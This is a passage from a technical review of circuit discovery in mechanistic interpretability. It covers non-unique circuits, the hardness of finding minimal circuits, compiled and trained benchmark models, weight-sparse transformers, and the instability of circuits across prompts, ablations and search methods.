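- 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly.
- An average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, each a consistent way of reading its neurons as logic gates.
- 159 minimal mappings between candidate algorithms and parts of the network, all with perfect scores when they tested the mappings by intervention.

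Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, and conclude that the field's criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation.

The counts may overstate the disagreement. A neuron might compute AND if a researcher reads its high activation as 1. Reading that activation as 0 turns the neuron into NAND and changes the next gate to match, but both readings describe the same computation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few on which a circuit could fail. Neither point explains why so many different circuits work, or why the network trained on digits had thousands.

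In another toy experiment, researchers used increasingly demanding tests to choose between two subcircuits of a small network. Observation could not distinguish them, because both matched the full network equally well on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs. The researchers then changed the values of nodes that the subcircuits shared with the full network. When the new values were within the normal range, one subcircuit predicted the full network's response slightly better. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the network's activation function levels off. All of them failed when the researchers set nodes outside the subcircuits to extreme values.

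Finally, the researchers used counterfactuals, exchanging activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Several candidate subcircuits scored perfectly when the activations inside them were exchanged. When the researchers instead exchanged everything outside the subcircuit, the candidate that earlier interventions had slightly favoured did best. But several versions of it, with the same nodes and different edges, still had identical scores.

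The OR model shows why the components outside a circuit matter when testing it. If A is clean and B is corrupted, the output is 1, so {A} is sufficient. If A is corrupted and B is clean, the output is still 1, so {A} omits a component that can also produce the behaviour. Only {A, B} passes this second test, but the minimality criterion excludes it because {A} or {B} alone is sufficient.

### The size and difficulty of the search

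If several circuits are faithful, researchers might choose the smallest, but finding it can be extremely hard. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Chen and colleagues infer from a similar count that testing all combinations is "an NP problem", though they say they can't fully prove it. A large number of combinations doesn't make a problem hard by itself. For example, a road map also has an enormous number of routes, but a computer can find the shortest one quickly.

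Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output is NP-hard in general, because it includes the hitting set problem as a special case. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when several conditions all hold, and each condition is an OR of some components. A circuit then reproduces the output of 1 if it contains at least one component from every condition, and finding the smallest such set of components is the hitting set problem. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of components. Even guaranteeing a set within a fixed multiple of the smallest size is NP-hard.

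Greedy searches need less computation than exhaustive ones but can return a much larger circuit than necessary. Suppose a behaviour requires A OR B, A OR C and A OR D. Then {A} is enough, but a search that tests A first will remove it, because B, C and D satisfy all three conditions, and will then have to keep those three. Hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't show that circuits in trained language models are this difficult to find.

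Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that combines six components by XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
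| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough on its own. The five subset-minimal circuits in this network are {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

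The weaker grades of minimality take fewer tests. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the number of components, or about 15 tests for 32,491 edges. The search puts the components in a fixed order and looks for a point where removing the first k leaves a faithful circuit and removing one more breaks it. Such a point exists because the circuit is faithful with nothing removed and unfaithful with everything removed, and binary search finds it. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, which is roughly a billion for the same 32,491 edges.

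A locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. If removing a whole group left a faithful circuit, putting back all but one of its members would keep it faithful, so that one could have been removed on its own. This condition can fail, as it does in the IOI results. With a tolerance of 0.2 in the logit difference, the naive 13-head circuit is faithful to GPT-2 small, but the 26-head circuit that contains it isn't.

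### Formal guarantees

Researchers usually test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that it holds throughout a continuous region. A circuit C of a model G is input-robust around an example x if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f_C and f_G are the outputs, ε sets the size of the region and δ is the permitted error. Patching robustness keeps the input at x and lets the components outside the circuit take every combination of values that some input in a chosen region can produce. The error still has to stay within δ.

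To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input and give the combined network to a verifier, which calculates bounds on the outputs and tries to prove that their difference never exceeds δ. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs, and the full network supplies the values outside the circuit. They report that in image models, even tiny changes to the input broke the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. They haven't shown that the method works for language models, whose size and discrete inputs would both be obstacles.

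The guarantee concerns whether outputs match, so its value depends on which interventions it covers. In the OR model, {A} matches the full model on both inputs and passes the input robustness test. It fails patching robustness if the region includes both inputs, because setting B to 1 when x = 0 makes the circuit output 1, while the model outputs 0.

Patching robustness doesn't guarantee a unique circuit either. In the XOR network, a verifier would certify both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} for all four inputs, because the components outside each circuit always cancel out. One circuit copies x₂ directly, and the other reconstructs it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂.

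### Whether the answer has to be unique

Several valid circuits may reflect real redundancy in the model. In the OR model, either component is enough, and a method that returns only {A} misses this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such redundancy overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same evidence. For underspecification, it recommends restricting the explanations that researchers allow, for instance by penalising complexity. For overdetermination, it recommends more targeted interventions.

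Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in Pythia models, where circuits with different edges appeared to implement the same computation. They suggest that search algorithms sample from a class of equivalent circuits. If so, researchers can report the class, or the edges that recur in most runs, instead of presenting one circuit as the mechanism. This approach works less well for the many interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for single circuits. Some of those may differ only in their labels, but others could assign different computations to the same neuron, which isn't redundancy in the model.

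A circuit can also be useful without being unique. In the OR model, {A} predicts the output for every input, but it wrongly predicts that removing A will stop the behaviour, so it would mislead someone who wanted to delete a harmful capability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes judging an explanation by how well it answers a stated set of questions about the model, including questions about interventions. Two explanations that answer all of them equally well are interchangeable for that purpose, though they may differ on other questions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) takes a related approach by asking whether two models share an interpretation, which researchers can investigate without first stating what the interpretation is.

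Richer interventions can narrow the set of candidates, as the patches in the OR model did. But the number of possible combinations rises quickly with the number of components patched together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can save effort by testing only the combinations for which the remaining candidates imply different results. For example, if the candidates are {A} and {B}, noising A is enough to distinguish them. If the output doesn't change, {A} can't be the whole mechanism.

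## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

When several circuits fit a model's behaviour, researchers can't tell which one a search should have found. *CircuitKIT* gives an example from the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Circuits from EAP and its variants restored the behaviour completely in a patching test, but they contained only nine or ten of 15 heads from the hand-made circuit. Either the search missed heads that matter or the hand-made circuit is wrong. To rule out the second possibility, researchers build models whose mechanism they choose in advance.

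### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate operations pick out certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

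Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler takes six steps:

1. Trace the program to get a graph of its operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head. Here an MLP marks every "x" with 1 and other tokens with 0, and a head averages the marks.
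4. Assign the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The program then describes the mechanism exactly, but the model is very different from a trained one because most of its weights and activations are zero and it has no superposition.

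Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original has a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. Training only the projection therefore still changed how the model computed its answers, and the program it was compiled from no longer described it exactly.

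### Training a network to implement a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow compiled programs. They assigned each component of a program to a head or MLP in a new transformer. During training, they ran the program and the transformer on the same input, replaced the values of matching components with their values from a second input, and penalised the transformer if the two outputs differed.

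This penalty alone isn't enough, because it never tests the unassigned components. Suppose the program and the assigned part of the transformer both compute 3x + 2, but two unassigned components add x and −x. These cancel, so every test of the assigned part succeeds. Patching just one of them would still change the output, so the true circuit would be larger than the intended one. Gupta and colleagues therefore also changed the unassigned components during training and penalised any effect on the answer. A third penalty keeps the unaltered model accurate.

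InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues examined 16 of the program-based models and the IOI model in detail. Resampling or mean-ablating a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. But in one model, half of the components outside the circuit changed at least 75% of the outputs when zero-ablated, possibly because the training lets spare components contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

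### How well searches recover the built-in circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored five search methods by how well they separated the circuit's edges from the rest. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a mask method (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on hand-made circuits had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP did poorly, but this may be due more to how the models were trained than to the method. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they passed every intervention test.

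Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the edges that each method got wrong. Over 17 InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG made an average of 2.98 errors and EAP made 3.61. About three-quarters of these errors were missed edges, and the rest were edges wrongly included in the circuit.

Yin and colleagues' own method uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. It never intervenes on the model, yet it averaged 3.16 errors, close to EAP-IG's average. It may do this well because each InterpBench model performs only one task, so most of what varies inside it serves that task. In a language model, components can vary together without influencing each other. When Yin and colleagues applied their method to features in GPT-2 small, it linked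 words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst. They call this link spurious and suggest that the two often occur in the same sentences.

The ranking of methods can also reverse on built models. Actually patching every edge gave the lowest circuit-model distance in GPT-2 small, but on the known-circuit model that Mueller and colleagues trained, its AUC was 0.28, worse than random scores (0.44) and far worse than EAP-IG-activations (0.81). Either the built model is unusual, or how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it has the right edges.

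### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten InterpBench models. For a circuit S of a model M, they measured

F(S) = −average D_KL(M‖S) on 100 prompts, and

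Q(S) = the share of answers on 100 other prompts where S agrees with M.

For the greater-than task, Q is instead the share of answers that name a later year. Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampling, using three donor prompts for each test prompt, but they measured F with resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

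They made the circuits by editing the reference, removing some of its edges at random and adding the same number of others. For acronyms they swapped whole heads. The edits ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit. They used no search, so a bad search can't explain the misrankings. The next table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked. The brackets show how many percentage points of Q the preferred circuit lost on average in those pairs.

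| Task | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstrings | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3 | 1.1–21.6 | 8.4–70.2 |

Most of these mistakes are small under resampling. The median loss on the four published tasks was 1 point, which for IOI is three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings may therefore be due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Losses of at least 5 points occurred in 333 of 50,535 pairs (0.7%), compared with 21% under zero ablation. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

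Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from real searches, running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges) 30 times on each task. On the four published tasks, the worse of two circuits from the same method had the higher faithfulness under resampling in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Under zero ablation, the rates were between 37.6% and 44.1%. The rates under resampling are higher than for edited circuits, but the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, probably because repeated runs of one method produce circuits of similar quality.

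A different score doesn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between these circuits, KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of those it was worse by at least 5 points.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion, which arises in three steps:

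1. The experimenter replaces the signals on every connection outside the circuit.
2. The components inside the circuit now receive a mixture of normal and replaced inputs, and compute different outputs from them.
3. Later components receive these altered outputs, so the final score also depends on how well the circuit copes with the replacements.

For example, suppose a strong component adds 3 to the logit difference, but only while another component sends it a constant signal. A weak component, which doesn't need the signal, adds 1 on 80% of prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest. The full model is always right. Circuit B keeps the strong component and circuit W keeps the weak one, and neither includes the source of the constant. Under resampling, every donor prompt supplies the same constant, so B is always right and W isn't. Under zero ablation, the constant disappears and B gives the two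 answers equal probability. B's average KL divergence from the model is then 0.55 and W's is 0.36, so W is rated more faithful.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits from the searches and references that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other. For 96 of the 100 pairs, faithfulness ranked the better circuit higher on both sets with at least one selection.

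Restoring most of the signals brings both circuits close to the intact model, so a change in their ranking is less surprising. The smallest restorations are more informative. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component, was enough to reverse the ranking. With so many attempts, some reversals could still be luck, though the check on separate prompts makes this less likely. The restored signals may also carry information about the answer that the circuit couldn't compute itself. In that case the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, and the evaluation correctly penalises it.

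The study's main limitation is that Q also measures behaviour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can agree with the model without containing its mechanism. In their tests, circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit in nine of the ten InterpBench models, and both scored 100% in the tenth, so choosing by Q would not reliably select the built-in circuit.

Because Q always uses resampling, the comparison also favours resampling over the other ablations. Part of the high misranking rate under zero ablation comes from disagreement between two ways of replacing signals. This disagreement is expected in the InterpBench models, because Gupta and colleagues had already found that zero ablation affects components outside the circuit.

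The InterpBench references are also larger than the mechanisms they represent. InterpBench defines circuits by their components, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component, the practice that inflated accuracy in the tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues. This turned a circuit of 30 edges into one of 587. Geng and colleagues checked that the enlarged circuits gave the same outputs as the originals, but many of their edits replaced edges that the listed circuit doesn't contain. This may partly explain why resampling caused fewer misrankings in most of the built models.

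### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach lets the model learn its own mechanism but makes that mechanism easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each node in these models' circuits is a single neuron or channel, and each edge is a single weight.

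The tests used 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a learned mask kept as few nodes as possible and set the others to their average over the training data. At the same accuracy on the task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

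The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

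A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model wrongly close a flat list with two. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model, which supports the proposed algorithm.

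Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several functions. Gao and colleagues also say that mean ablation isn't a perfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

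Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go too far when they argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models. EAP's circuits agreed with the full model on only 26% of answers in one InterpBench model, compared with 90% for IOI in GPT-2 small. If unusually small gradients cause the failures, EAP could work better in models that weren't trained to implement a known mechanism. Failure on a built model is a reason to investigate a method, but success doesn't show that the method works on models that perform many tasks at once.

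Faithfulness misranks circuits both on the published tasks and in the built models, and results from the built models seem to underestimate the problem. Among circuits from the four searches, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs on the published tasks under resampling and 8.7% in the InterpBench models. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the gap may not come from how the models were trained.

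Dense models of similar ability failed on the same long lists as the weight-sparse model. This is some evidence that they also average over brackets, as the sparse model does, but other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues looked for a closer connection by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model uses corresponding information. However, the training rewarded the two models for matching, and the experiments don't show that both compute the answer in the same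 steps.

Explanations of individual weights seem to transfer less well from sparse to dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train one at the level of the most capable systems. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which patterns to look for in larger models, or training a bridged model only on a narrow behaviour such as deception.

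## Whether circuits survive changes of data, method and analyst

Ordinary language models have no built-in circuit to check results against, but researchers can change part of an analysis, such as the prompts, search method or type of ablation, and see whether they get the same result.

### Changing the ablation and the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept published circuits fixed and changed only the way of testing them. They list six choices behind every such test:

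- how finely the graph divides the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to substitute
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% came from mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. The next table shows how other choices moved this figure.

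| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at specific token positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
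| Average the percentages for each prompt | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

The last change in the table affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate this second average. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on many individual prompts.

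Some changes of method also change which circuit is correct. In the compiled model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does under zero ablation, which removes the information. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit but searched with resampling, so their search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in one that reverses a sequence.

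"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" concludes that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also chooses an ablation and a score. For IOI, it suggests zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. Some tests therefore disagree because they ask different questions about the model. But results also depend on the order of averaging and the number of sentences used to compute a mean, and these choices don't correspond to different questions.

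### Resampling the prompts

After settling on a test, a researcher still has to choose a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate calculated from that sample. The effect of patching an edge differs from one pair of prompts to the next, so the average over all possible prompts has to be estimated from the sample. The coefficient of variation, σ/|μ|, measures how much the effect varies between prompts relative to its average. Méloux and colleagues found that it was often about 0.5 when they actually patched the edges of GPT-2 small, but often exceeded 1 when they used EAP's gradient estimates. The approximation therefore adds noise to an effect that already differs between prompts.

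Searches average over many prompts, which reduces the error from a coefficient of variation of 1. Averaging over n prompts divides the spread by √n, so 100 prompts would leave an error of about 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to distinguish a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank edges with nearly equal scores. If a search keeps only the edges above a cutoff, small errors can therefore change which edges near the cutoff it keeps.

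To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard overlap,

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit.

They also searched on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. Circuit error in the next table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models.

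| Change to the data | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Surprisingly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and the rest of the sample is repeats. The error rates are hard to compare because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the Llama circuits did badly.

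Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found greater-than circuits with 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which values they patched in. On IOI, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

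Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the proven result that circuits need not be unique. More prompts or better estimates could reduce the instability, but they would not make circuits unique. For some GPT-2 small tasks, the overlaps between circuits clustered around more than one value. This could mean that several distinct circuits fit equally well, or just that a few borderline edges appear in some circuits and not in others.

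### Crossing seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, changed the data and the settings together. The study asks whether a company could use a circuit in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts examining the same model should then reach compatible descriptions. Mahale fixed the plan of analysis in advance and searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with every combination of seven choices, taking each option from published software:

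- seven objectives for the search, one of which crashed every time
- seven ways of ablating
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, for the ablations that use one
- four scores for evaluating circuits
- three thresholds for deciding how large the circuit should be
- two wordings of the prompts
- five random samples of prompts

The six working objectives gave 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits with a median overlap of 0.04, compared with about 0.003 for random circuits of the median size, 200 edges.

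A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers are mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). With n_c for the number of analyses that give statement c and N for the total, the share of pairs that give different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

F was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28.5%.

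Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. About a third had 10, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can't have an overlap above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one, and 18% of all pairs are of this kind. At least 87% of the "early layers, distributed" statements came from circuits with 5,000 edges or more. Random circuits of that size also all give the same statement, because they include every component of the model. The next table separates the effect of size from other causes.

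| Pairs compared | Different statements | Different statements, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same evaluation score | 59.4% | – |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, comparing only the layers named | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest measure of instability. Analysts who found circuits of the same size would name different layers 27% of the time, which is too often for an official document but less often than if they had chosen circuits at random. Standardising any single choice other than the evaluation score lowered the overall figure by at most about 3 points.

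### Different edges, similar behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits all did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target next. They made separate sets of prompts from words of different frequency in the training data, plus a control set with a natural mixture of frequencies. Running ACDC three times for each of the five sets in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

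Within a model, circuits from different frequency bands had average overlaps of 0.37 to 0.76. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. A researcher who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

To test whether edges found for only one set of prompts were specialised for that set, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five sets and measured accuracy on that set and on the others. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should mainly help with rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own set and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the original set. Edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered practically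 all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule worked equally well on each other's data, but edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule. These two mechanisms are very different, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference.

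The circuits for the copying task aren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the common-word circuits' edges, which may explain the difference. When the study was repeated with subject-verb agreement, the gap reversed in four of the five models, but edges specific to one set again helped with the others.

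Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. They took this as evidence of a shared computation. But the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the stream probably already contains the answer. Transferring a finished answer would change the output no matter how the model had computed it.

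### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale considered the possibility that different circuits do the same job and rejected it. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if errors were independent. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helps predict which prompts another got right.

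The studies differ in what they changed, which circuits they accepted and how they measured similarity.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Seven choices, including search, ablation and score |
| Held constant | Search, ablation and score, with one threshold per model | Model and task |
| Edges per circuit | About 400–3,600 in most models | 10–10,000 |
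| Overlap | 0.37–0.80 on average | Median 0.04 |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other prompts | Agreement on individual prompts, corrected for chance |

Changing the ablation can change the question being tested, as it did in the compiled models, and this may be why some of Mahale's circuits differ. Changing only the prompts is closer to repeating the same experiment.

Many of Mahale's circuits also perform the task badly. Over half of them came from settings that evaluated a circuit by comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing it hurts the model. A circuit can pass that test without reproducing the behaviour on its own. Average accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. Circuits with 51% accuracy are practically guessing between two names, and two circuits that guess have a kappa of about zero whatever components they contain. In the copying study, nearly every circuit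 kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The search methods probably contributed to the difference, since Mahale used the gradient-based EAP family. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same sizes as their ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of 15% or less in the four larger models.

Poor accuracy can't explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits. But the copying study might have found a similarly low kappa if it had calculated it. In the four larger models, its circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy and agreed on 78–93% of prompts. Circuits with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on about 79–92%. This rough comparison, based on averages, suggests that the circuits in both studies may succeed on most of the same prompts but fail on different ones.

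The two results are therefore compatible. With the method held constant, circuits with different edges can perform a task about equally well on new inputs, so different edges are poor evidence of different mechanisms. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that the mechanisms are the same, and neither study identifies what information the individual edges carry. A more direct comparison would match Mahale's accurate circuits for size and test each one under the others' settings. Mahale had planned a replication in Pythia-160m but had not run it as of August 2026.

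### Comparing with random circuits and random networks

A hypothesis test estimates how often a result as good as the observed one would occur if the claim were false. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests for three properties: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into models, had these properties, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

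One simple test compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size:

1. Choose a score, such as accuracy with everything outside the circuit ablated.
2. Compute it for the circuit on prompts that the search didn't use.
3. Draw B random sets with the same number of edges and compute the score for each.
4. Count the random sets that do at least as well, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

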